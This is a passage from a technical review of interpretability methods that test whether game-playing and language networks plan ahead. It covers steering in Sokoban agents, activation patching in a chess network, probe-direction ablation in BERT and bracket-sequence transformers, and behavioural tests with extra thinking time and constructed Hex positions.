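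Adding box directions in layer 2 changed the route in 72.7% of Box-Shortcut levels, so we can't conclude that the network ignores them there. The agent seems to use the representation in some situations but not in others. In the nine-layer agent, the box probe is somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but steering box routes works far better at layer 6. Someone who tracked steering only in the layer with the best probe score could therefore date causal use too late or miss it.

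### Why a second study found weaker steering

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most of the handcrafted levels used by Bush and colleagues do not require long-term planning. They instead used the hard levels of the standard Sokoban dataset, which greedy play cannot solve. They edited the network at single moments in play and checked whether the agent's action changed as intended.

Their edit also differs. For activations *h* and a probe direction *p*, it is

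*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / |*p*|²) · max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*)

Here *α* is a target for the probe's score rather than a multiplier. If the score *h* · *p* is already above *α*, the activations stay the same; otherwise the edit raises the score to exactly *α*. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. They report that they needed this more precise method to see any effect on hard levels. It would also suit comparing checkpoints, because if the activations double and the probe's weights halve, the added vector doubles too and the relative strength of the edit stays constant.

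The results include an average effect over all the alternative moves tried and a best case, which counts a success if any of three alternatives works without an obvious deadlock. The best case is included because some edits fail for good reason, for instance when a push would leave a box stuck against a wall. The last column below, calculated from the average, shows how often at least one of three independent attempts would succeed.

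| Probe | F1 | Average effect (%) | Best case (%) | Three independent attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The best-case figures are close to what three attempts would produce anyway, so they add little support for the weaker probes. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction but steers slightly worse.

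The two studies broadly agree on box directions but seem to contradict each other on agent directions, where success rates are above 90% in one study and 7.1% in the other. The studies use different networks, probes, edits and labels. Taufeeque and colleagues predict the direction in which the agent leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues predict the direction in which it arrives. But most of the difference in success rates probably comes from what the agent has to do in each experiment.

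Bush and colleagues edit the whole short path, repeat the edit at every step and offer the agent one other way to reach the same boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues edit only the square where the agent, box or target is, so the activations at other squares still hold the original plan, and they note that this contradiction may cause some of their failures. They found that the agent usually returns to a better plan once the editing stops. In a nearly empty level, it followed a steered box route during the four steps of editing, then found a shorter one and switched to it. Repeating the edit prevents this recovery, which makes success more likely but shows less about how strongly a single change in the plan affects behaviour.

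The agent's situation also matters. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent chooses a path before it reaches any box. In the hard levels, it is often pushing a box or walking to a particular side of one, so the box plan largely determines where it must go. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a simple level with two equally good paths, steering with the agent-direction probe did make the agent follow the path they chose. Their result therefore matches that of Bush and colleagues in similar conditions.

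The 2025 analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues helps to separate the remaining causes. Without using a probe, they edited the channels that carry the agent's planned movements and changed the action in 53.2% of cases. The comparable best-case figure for the agent-direction probe was 20.7%, so a poorly chosen probe direction seems to explain a good part of the probe's weak effect. Editing the box-movement channels was still much more effective, at 86.3%. The researchers attribute this difference to moments when the agent is pushing a box, because the agent-movement channels affect its actions only when it isn't. The test included those moments.

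The agent therefore appears to use its planned walks mainly when the box plan leaves the choice open. This means the two kinds of direction could begin to influence the agent at different points in training, and the date measured for agent directions will depend heavily on the test levels. Box directions are a better general marker of planning in Sokoban because they influence the agent in both handcrafted and standard levels.

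### Steering at every checkpoint

All these Sokoban experiments used trained agents, so they show that the finished network uses its plan, but not when it began to do so. No published study appears to have repeated them across the agent's checkpoints. The maze study comes closest among work on game-playing agents, with 60 equally spaced checkpoints saved over about 800 million steps, but most of its results come from one of them. The overall pattern of activations that mark where the agent still has to go also appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels drifted. The summary does not report how steering success changed over training.

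Bush and colleagues have already fitted probes to the Sokoban agent that supply a set of steering directions for each of their 50 checkpoints. Steering in all three layers on both types of Shortcut level, with five trained and five random probes, would take 600,000 episodes at a single strength. At no more than 120 steps each, that is at most 72 million steps, less than a third of the original training run. Using more random probes and searching over *α* would multiply the number of steps, but the agent would not need any further training.

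The definition of success would have to change, however. An early agent may take the long path because of the edit and then push a box into a corner. The original rule counts this as a failure, so the success rate would partly measure how well the agent plays. Recording the agent's path separately from whether it solves the level would avoid this problem. The researcher would also need to run each checkpoint without any edit. If an untrained agent wanders onto the long path in a third of the levels, a steering success rate of a third doesn't show that the edit had any effect.

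A positive steering result at an early checkpoint would also need support from the probe score. Steering shows that later parts of the network respond to a direction, but not that the network represents a plan along that direction during normal play. In the two-line network, adding *d* to *h*₂ shifts the output as soon as the weight on *h*₂ is above zero, even if *h*₂ never varies on real inputs. For the network to causally use a plan, the representation must vary with the agent's future moves, and the network must respond when someone changes that representation.

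Negative results raise a different problem, because the steering directions come from the probes. A probe that predicts poorly at an early checkpoint will probably also give a poor direction, so steering will tend to succeed only after probe accuracy rises, regardless of when the network began using the information. Steering the earlier network with directions from a slightly later checkpoint can partly check for this, provided the network represents the information along the same directions at both checkpoints. If the later directions work, the original failure was due to the earlier probe.

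## Activation patching and ablation

Unlike steering with probe directions, activation patching does not need a probe, because the inserted activations come from the network itself. Ablation does not need one either if the researcher removes a whole component instead of a direction.

### Patching a chess position

In a typical chess experiment, the clean input is a board with one winning move. The corrupted input is the same board with a small change, such as one displaced piece, that makes this move bad. The researcher runs the network on the clean board but replaces the activations at one place with those from the corrupted board. If the network gives the winning move probability *p* without the patch and *p*′ with it, the effect is the drop in log odds:

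Δ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′))

A Δ of 1.88, for example, lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%. A patch can have an effect only where the activations in the two runs differ, so the choice of corrupted board determines what the test can detect.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but they studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move from the final vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. They guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the vectors of the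 squares involved in those moves.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. To find positions that call for look-ahead, they compared Leela with a much smaller network. They kept a puzzle if Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the continuation and the small network gave none of them more than 10%. The small network also had to give at least 50% probability to the opponent's reply, so that the continuation was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

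The researchers also used the small network to choose the corrupted boards. They kept changes that took Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds by no more than 0.2. A change that a simple rule could detect would probably have affected the small network too.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4. Counting each player's turn as a move, h4 is the target of the third move. Patching has the largest effect at the square where the two boards differ in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6, where the immediate move lands, in the late layers. The averages over all puzzles follow the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds by an average of 1.88, compared with 0.55 for the most sensitive of the remaining squares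 in each puzzle.

Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move. An attention head copies information between squares, and its 4,096 weights set how much each square receives from each other square. In head 12 of layer 12, one weight controls the flow from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer continuations, they blocked the flow out of the third move's target in the heads that match the moving piece. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

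A probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The future move can therefore be read from Leela's activations, but the evidence that Leela's choice depends on the information at that square comes from the interventions.

However, the puzzles are not typical chess positions. In 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%. The experiments also followed only one line of play, so they don't show that Leela compares alternatives.

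Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 positions where the same network is about equally likely to choose either of two lines. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, which is expected if the network weighs the lines against each other. Cruz also extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe reads the seventh only weakly. Cruz does not claim to have distinguished planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

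A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations of each Leela layer through the network's output stage to see which move that layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. Patching and ablation had similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles. The late layers seem to override the solution with a preference for safe moves, since steering against this preference recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. Measuring the change in log odds still detects the look-ahead, but recording only the move played would miss it.

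All the causal evidence in these three studies concerns one finished network, so it gives no date for when look-ahead emerged. Repeating the experiment on earlier checkpoints would be difficult because the filters require Leela to solve the puzzles. Choosing new puzzles for each checkpoint would change the test. Keeping the same puzzles would make early effects look small, because a move that already has a low probability has less to lose. One partial remedy is to divide Δ by the drop in log odds that the whole corrupted board causes:

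share = Δ / (log odds on clean board − log odds on corrupted board)

This works only if the checkpoint responds differently to the two boards. If it doesn't, it probably isn't looking ahead in those positions, or at least its choice of move doesn't depend on looking ahead.

### Removing what a probe can read

Patching replaces everything stored at one place. To test a single property, such as the direction of the next push, a researcher can remove only the directions that carry it. *Amnesic Probing* does this in four steps:

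1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its class vectors form the rows of a matrix *W*.
2. Remove those directions from the activations *h*: *h*′ = *h* − *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹*Wh*. Since *Wh*′ = 0, this probe can no longer tell any two inputs apart.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, until no linear probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
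4. Run the rest of the network on the result, and compare its performance with that after removing the same number of random directions.

The comparison matters because removing directions can do damage whatever they represent. The researchers applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 activations per word, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

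| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT's predictions depend heavily on part of speech. A probe can also find where phrases start, but removing that information at this layer doesn't hurt predictions, perhaps because BERT has already used it in earlier layers. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the method removes almost everything and random removal hurts predictions nearly as much.

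The Sokoban agent would soon have the same problem. Each square has only 32 activations per layer, and a probe with five classes can remove up to five directions per round, so six rounds could leave only two directions.

### A used signal and two that seem unused

Decodability and causal use are easier to separate when we know in advance what a network must compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. They also probed for the number of open brackets (depth) and how far apart two symbols are in the nesting structure (distance).

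Probes decode the most recent open bracket perfectly, but they decode depth and distance less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between predicted and true values. Removing the depth directions from the last layer had little effect. Removing eight of the 64 dimensions to target distance lowered accuracy on widely separated bracket pairs by 1.5 points, compared with 48.5 for eight random dimensions. The network has two layers with one attention head each, and at a closing bracket the second head attends almost entirely to the matching open bracket. Blocking that connection in harder versions of the task lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection.

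Sharma and colleagues also tracked the depth probe and the attention to the matching bracket through training. Both had levelled off by step 5,000 of 500,000, when the network already did the task almost perfectly. The researchers intervened only on finished networks, but the curves are still a reason for caution when dating an ability. Two signals can rise together with performance even if, in the finished network, removing one has almost no effect and blocking the other ruins performance.

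The network may still use depth or distance, however. When the researchers removed probe directions from the vectors that the second head uses to decide where to attend, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original ablation may have come too late, after attention had used the information. The researchers report no random control for this second test, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

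### The channels that carry the Sokoban plan

In Sokoban, researchers can ablate the plan without a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their agent's hidden state and labelled 59 as path channels, which encode future movements of the boxes or the agent. The other 37 mainly hold short-term information, such as the next action or the positions of targets.

To ablate a channel, the researchers set its stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from the observation and the other channels. This removes what the channel has carried over from earlier steps but keeps its activations closer to their normal range than a permanent zero would. Ablating the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also ablated random sets of 37 path channels, which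 still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

They also disabled the competition between routes in a level with two equally good routes for a box. When they zeroed the weights through which the stronger direction normally suppresses the weaker one, both routes stayed active. Unlike the drop in solve rate alone, this result is evidence about how the agent chooses a plan.

These results again come from a finished agent, although the researchers found the same kinds of channels in four others trained independently. Their automatic labelling method, which scores each channel by how well it predicts later movements, could in principle label the channels at every checkpoint. The ablation could still miss early planning, because it tests whether the agent carries a plan from one step to the next. An early agent that rebuilt a short plan before every move might perform almost as well after the ablation.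 The drop in solve rate would also tend to grow as the agent improves, because an agent that solves few levels can only drop by a small amount.

### Necessary and sufficient

Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original information was necessary for the right output, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose units *a* and *b* both carry the plan, with 1 for "push right" and 0 for "don't". If the network pushes right when at least one of them is 1, restoring either unit is sufficient, but neither is necessary. If it pushes right only when both are 1, each is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone.

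Sharma and colleagues ran the sufficiency test by changing the type of an opening bracket and then restoring clean activations at the matching closing bracket. Restoring them before the second layer's attention recovered none of the lost performance, and restoring them afterwards recovered all of it. They point out that the full recovery is inevitable, because nothing after that point can bring in different information. The failure just before is the informative result, because it shows that the opening bracket's type arrives through that attention step.

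### When an intervention has no effect

Redundancy can hide causal use, as in the case where either unit is enough. Sharma and colleagues also trained four networks to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking one connection in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also sent the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both connections. A test of one fixed component could therefore misdate causal use if a network shifts a computation between layers during training.

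Later layers can also restore what an ablation removes. *Amnesic Probing* removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, and probes on the following layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and the later layers apparently rebuilt the property from the information that remained. The Sokoban agent has even more opportunity to rebuild what was removed, because it receives the board again at every tick.

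The intervention may also use the wrong direction or strength, as in some of the steering experiments. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, probed four language models for the kind of event that would come next in a story. Gemma had the highest probe scores, but steering it along a probe's direction did not give the same control over later events as in OLMo. The direction or strength may have been wrong, or Gemma may not use the information.

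Patching may also show no clear effect because the two inputs are too similar. Cruz found that probes can read the opponent's reply from Leela's activations, although patching the reply's square had no clear effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. If the network predicts the same reply on both boards, patching replaces that information with identical information.

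### When an intervention does have an effect

A large effect can come from activations that the network never produces on its own. Patching reduces this risk because it uses real activations, but combining one square's activations from a corrupted board with 63 from a clean one may still be unnatural. Setting activations to zero is riskier if they are normally far from zero. The bracket network lost 48.5 points under random removal, so an intervention can do a lot of harm without targeting anything specific.

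The size of the activations also matters. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added noise to the activations of a small OLMo model and measured how much noise made probes fail. The late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as the early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. After rescaling, the ratio fell to about two. Comparing checkpoints using fixed-size noise or fixed-strength steering could produce the same error. Patching and projection adjust automatically because they insert or remove values at the scale of the network's own activations.

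### From causal use to planning

Even a clean causal result may show only what controls the current output. In the Sokoban agent, the channels with the strongest effect carry only the next action. Editing one set of them changed the agent's move as intended in 99.7% of cases, more often than editing the box-movement channels did. Effect size is therefore a poor measure of planning, since it would rank channels with no information about later moves highest.

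Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore propose a stricter test for language models. A representation of a future word or concept counts as planning only if it meets two conditions:

1. it causes the model to produce that word or concept later, not just as the very next word (forward planning);
2. it causes the model to write a context that prepares for it (backward planning).

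A model that reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model can write "is" without representing which city follows.

Researchers tested the Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned word "accountant" requires "an" instead of "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest in this analysis, chose "an" reliably. The researchers broke the activations down into interpretable features and found some that represent the planned word. Switching these off made correct uses of "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly given "a" the higher probability, multiplying these features by five strongly raised the probability of "an",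 even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help.

The feature for a planned word such as "accountant" seems to favour "an" largely through other features that choose the article, rather than directly. When the researchers froze all the other features, its effect became much weaker.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The researchers edited the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, replacing one sound with another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. To test whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the edit and had the steered model complete them. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so the edit had changed the earlier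 words without making the new rhyme more likely. The models had planned forward, but they showed little sign of planning backward, which would mean choosing the earlier words to lead to the rhyme.

The chess evidence has the opposite gap, in that the experiments don't test the forward condition separately. In the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, information about the third move affects the first move, which prepares for it. But this version chooses the third move in a new pass on a new board and keeps no memory between passes, so the representation can influence the third move only through the first.

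The Sokoban agent has a memory, so researchers can test both conditions. An inserted plan for a box should change both the later push and the walk that brings the agent to the correct side of the box. The Cutoff levels already provide some evidence of preparation in the finished agent, since marking its later walk into the corridor can change an earlier push. Researchers could record the later push and the preparatory walk separately at each checkpoint to date the onset of each condition. In the Qwen-3 models, forward planning improved faster with size than backward planning. This is a good reason not to combine the two conditions into one score, although model size is not the same as training time.

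## Behavioural tests: extra thinking time and constructed positions

The result of a steering or ablation experiment depends on which direction or component the researcher picks. A behavioural test avoids this choice because it uses only the network's moves. Researchers give the Sokoban agent extra thinking time before its first move. In board games, they build positions where a player needs a particular idea to find the right move.

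### Holding the agent still

The researcher loads a level, shows the agent the opening board for *n* steps and ignores the moves it chooses. The board stays the same but the recurrent computation continues, so an agent with three ticks per step gets 3*n* extra ticks. The researcher then compares how many levels the agent solves with and without these thinking steps.

Guez and colleagues introduced the test. They gave five trained DRC networks up to 10 thinking steps on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler network built from an ordinary LSTM, whose memory is not arranged as a grid, did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the benefit shrank slightly with more than 16 steps.

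The network may lose its plan during a long wait. Bush and colleagues saw something like this when they removed the agent's figure from the board. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, but on some boards the routes later disappeared. Testing several values of *n* is therefore safer than relying on one.

Extra thinking time seems to help mainly by preventing early mistakes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails without any. Without the extra time, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels, which can make the rest of the level impossible.

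### Levels gained and levels lost

The studies do not all measure the benefit in the same way. Guez and Taufeeque, with their colleagues, report the net change in the success rate. When Bush and colleagues followed the benefit through training, they took 1,000 medium levels and counted those that a checkpoint fails by default but solves with five thinking steps. This count ignores any levels that the agent solves by default but fails after the delay. Suppose an agent has these results on 1,000 levels:

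| | Solved with delay | Failed with delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved without delay** | 550 | 50 |
| **Failed without delay** | 80 | 320 |

Of 1,000 levels, the network solves 600 without the delay and 630 with it, a net gain of 3 percentage points. With the delay, it solves 80 levels (8%) that it failed without it, and fails 50 that it had solved. If it had lost 80 levels instead of 50, the net gain would be zero, but the share of newly solved levels would still be 8%.

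The count of newly solved levels can even rise during training when thinking time is useless. Suppose an agent picks its moves partly at random and solves any level with probability *p*, with or without the delay. The chance that it fails a level on the first run and solves it on the second is

*p*(1 − *p*)

which is about 5% when *p* is 0.05, 25% when *p* is 0.5, and about 5% again when *p* is 0.95. The count therefore first rises and then falls as the agent gets better at the game. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring move is less random, but the delay changes its recurrent state and could still tip a borderline level either way.

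Reporting both the levels gained, *g*, and the levels lost, *l*, solves this problem. If the delay has no effect, each level that changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and *g* − *l* has a standard deviation of about √(*g* + *l*). In the example, this is √130, or about 11 levels, so a net gain of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The agent's skill also limits how much extra thinking time can help. The finished agent solves 97.3% of ordinary levels, so thinking time can add at most 2.7 points. Researchers use harder levels to leave more room for improvement. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer DRC agent and reset its memory at every step, so it could not carry a plan from one move to the next. It still solved about 95% of ordinary levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they kept medium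 levels that a three-layer agent also failed to solve in ten attempts.

Early checkpoints have the opposite problem on these sets. An agent that can barely get a box onto a target will fail most medium levels, even if thinking time improves its plan. Dividing the number of levels gained by the number the agent fails by default (80 out of 400 in the example, or 20%) makes strong agents easier to compare but doesn't help with weak ones. For weak agents, it would be better to score only the first push that cannot be undone.

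### Longer corridors need more thinking

An overall gain shows that the agent can use extra computation, but not what that computation does. At the start of an episode, the recurrent state contains nothing about the new level, so the extra ticks may only give it time to settle into a good encoding of the board. The ordinary LSTM's result is weak evidence against this explanation, because its state also has to settle and it gained nothing from the extra ticks. But networks of that type played Sokoban much worse, so they may have failed to gain for other reasons.

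Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels to test what the extra ticks do. The layout is much the same as in the Cutoff levels used for steering. The agent has to push the nearest box aside, because pushing it onto the target at the corridor's entrance would shut the agent out. In the new levels, however, the researchers systematically varied the corridor's length.

They made eight designs, each with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, then reflected and rotated the boards. They report 80 levels of each length, although eight designs in the eight possible orientations of a square board would give 64. They tested the finished agent with zero to five thinking steps and recorded how many it needed to solve at least half of the levels:

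| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed | Total ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 in its account of this result, but the design has 6.)

The correct first push is the same at every corridor length, but the reason for it is farther away in longer corridors, and the agent needs one more thinking step for every four squares added. A search that moves along the corridor would produce this pattern. If the agent only needed time for its state to settle, it should need about the same number of steps for every corridor. An agent following a rule such as "never push a box into a corridor entrance" would solve all four lengths without delay.

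The decoded plans show the same process. In five levels with 14-square corridors, the agent at first planned to step straight into the box and push it onto the nearby target. During the thinking steps, its planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan and pushed the box aside. It solved all five levels with thinking steps and none without them.

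The pattern does not prove that the agent compares alternative plans. A signal that spreads square by square from the far box and marks where the agent will have to walk would also take longer in a longer corridor. The agent would still be predicting a consequence of a push, because the signal would show that the entrance must stay clear, but it would not have to form two complete plans and choose the better one.

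Long corridors may also be harder because they look less like the training levels. Adding a long, empty side corridor to a level with a short corridor could test this. If the agent needs the extra time to trace a path to the far box, the empty corridor should make no difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also grouped ordinary levels by how many thinking steps the agent needed before it first solved them. Levels that took more thinking had longer optimal solutions on average, but thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first, examined. The agent's computation thus seems to grow with the length of the solution but not with the number of alternatives a conventional search examines. This makes sense if the agent extends several routes at once, as Bush and colleagues observed, because additional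 routes then need not take more ticks, though longer ones do.

The researchers ran the corridor test only on the finished agent. If they ran it on earlier checkpoints, the relation between corridor length and thinking steps would be a more specific marker of planning than the overall gain from extra thinking time, especially if they scored the first push instead of the whole level.

### Planning without a benefit from extra time

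An agent can also plan without gaining anything from thinking steps. The clearest case is a network without memory. It computes the same output every time it is given the same board, so the test must show zero gain. Yet Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both report evidence of plans inside a ResNet, a deep network without recurrence, trained on Sokoban. The chess network Leela is another example.

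In recurrent agents, the benefit of extra thinking time depends on how much planning the network completes before its first move. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared networks of different depths on a task where the agent sees the whole board. The four-layer network started with more complete plans than the two-layer network, which caught up over the next few steps. A deeper network may therefore gain less from a delay because it plans more within each step. During training, a network could likewise learn to extend its plan further per tick, and the benefit of thinking time would then shrink while its planning improved.

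The Sokoban agent also finds ways to give itself more time. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They give several reasons to think that most of these cycles are not accidents:

- Plans are worse than usual when a cycle begins. The box probe's F1 score is 51% at these moments, compared with 68% at matched moments outside cycles.
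- The plans then improve faster, by 0.96 points per step inside cycles compared with 0.60 outside.
- Six thinking steps at the start of a level remove about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long pause, the agent followed its original route for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained agents that could choose to stand still. The smaller the penalty for standing still compared with moving, the more often the agents stood still, while the total time spent in cycles and pauses stayed about the same.

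An agent that has learned to pace already gives itself some of the extra thinking time that the test provides, so forced thinking steps help it less. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this may explain the slow decline in benefit on medium levels late in training. A declining benefit is therefore not good evidence that the agent has stopped planning. Researchers could also count the cycles at each checkpoint, since more purposeful pacing would be a behavioural sign that the agent has begun to use extra computation.

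### Constructed positions in Hex

Thinking steps require a recurrent network, but researchers can test any game-playing network on constructed positions. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on empty cells, and each tries to connect their two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. Players cannot move or capture pieces, and there are no ties. A basic pattern is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces are not adjacent but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are as good as connected.

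*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* tested an AlphaZero agent on nine patterns of this kind at 21 checkpoints. Seven are useful to the player who has them, and the other two contain cells not worth filling. To test the bridge, the researchers placed one at a random spot on a nine-by-nine board and connected it to the player's edges. They then extended the opponent's chain until it was about to win, and added a few random pieces to make the position legal. The opponent attacked the bridge, and the agent passed only if it made the right reply and won. The researchers used 100 such positions for each pattern.

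The opponent's threat is necessary because AlphaZero earns nothing extra for winning quickly. In one endgame that the agent was almost certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Without the threat, agents passed the tests less often, probably because they took a slower route to the same win rather than because they didn't know the pattern. The results for useless cells are ambiguous for the same reason. At the end of training, the agent still played pointless moves in 25% of these tests. It may not recognise the cells, or it may have no reason to avoid them when it is winning anyway.

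For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes to tell boards with a pattern from boards without it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns, and trained new probes on the rearranged boards. They dated the start of learning to the first checkpoint where a score had risen 5% above its baseline.

By this measure, the behavioural tests began to improve before the probes did for all patterns except two, called ladders. Both methods levelled off near the end of training, and both indicated that the agent had learned the patterns with useless cells less well than the others. Probes detected ladders easily, but they also did well on the rearranged boards, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and have few possible positions. The early probe scores for ladders are therefore poor evidence that the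 network had learned the concept.

The Hex result doesn't necessarily contradict the worry that probes date an ability too early, because AlphaZero combines a trained network with a tree search that programmers wrote by hand. The search plays out possible continuations, guided by the network, and chooses a move. Training then teaches the network to predict the search's choices. When the researchers tested the two parts separately, the search began to pass before the network did when choosing moves on its own. They conclude that the search finds the patterns first and the network learns them later.

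This order makes sense, because a search can find a forced win by trying moves even if the network has no representation of a bridge. The behaviour of the whole program therefore does not show when the network learned to look ahead, and a researcher has to turn the search off to find out. The Sokoban agent has no hand-written search that could produce planning behaviour before the network learned to plan.

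The choice between a pass mark and a graded score also affects the date. The score of the correct move rose well above the average for all moves before the agent began to choose it reliably, which for the bridge happened about 60% of the way through training. To test whether the network was first learning which cells are neighbours, the researchers compared its first-layer weights for different cells. The neighbourhood structure began to appear only about halfway through training, after behaviour had first started to improve. What the network learned earlier is still unclear.

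### A simple rule can pass the test

A constructed position tests an ability only if the agent needs that ability to pass. In all the Hex tests of useful patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent could interpret all these positions as a call to interrupt that chain. However, pass rates differed slightly between patterns, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered somewhat. The researchers did not check whether the agent fails on the same boards where its network fails to represent the pattern.

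An agent that knows the bridge may still not be planning. When the opponent fills one of the bridge's two open cells, filling the other is a fixed response to a local pattern, and a network can learn it without evaluating any later move. These tests show when an agent starts using a concept, which doesn't establish that it is planning.

One remedy is to build pairs of positions that look alike but require different moves. In Hex, the second position could contain the same threat but a slightly different pattern, so that the usual reply loses. In Sokoban, the second level could have a second entrance to the corridor, so that pushing the nearest box onto its target is safe. An agent that follows a simple rule would make the same move in both positions, while one that looks ahead should choose different moves. The corridor levels already do something similar by varying how far ahead the agent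 has to look.

### Planning-like behaviour in open environments

Many environments have no single correct move to test for. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) therefore studied their agents much as biologists study foraging animals. The agents are recurrent networks without a built-in world model. They move around an arena of 96 by 96 squares but see only the 9 by 11 squares around them. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and the layout changes every episode.

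Trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches they had found. The researchers modelled which patch an agent would choose, using information from 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, which they eat, and avoided those where they had met more predators. The behaviour also changed abruptly during training. Agents stayed near their starting point until about 20,000 training iterations, then began to travel further, balance food against water and make more tools.

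This clearly dates a change in strategy, but not necessarily the start of planning. An agent could make the same trips by following a rule such as "when hungry, go back to the last safe place with cows". The agent would need memory to follow this rule, but it wouldn't have to compare the consequences of several routes.

Linear decoders applied to the networks' internal activity predicted the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, better than a baseline based on its average movement, and they became more accurate as the networks trained. However, the researchers had also trained these networks to output the agent's current position. When networks were trained without this extra target, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

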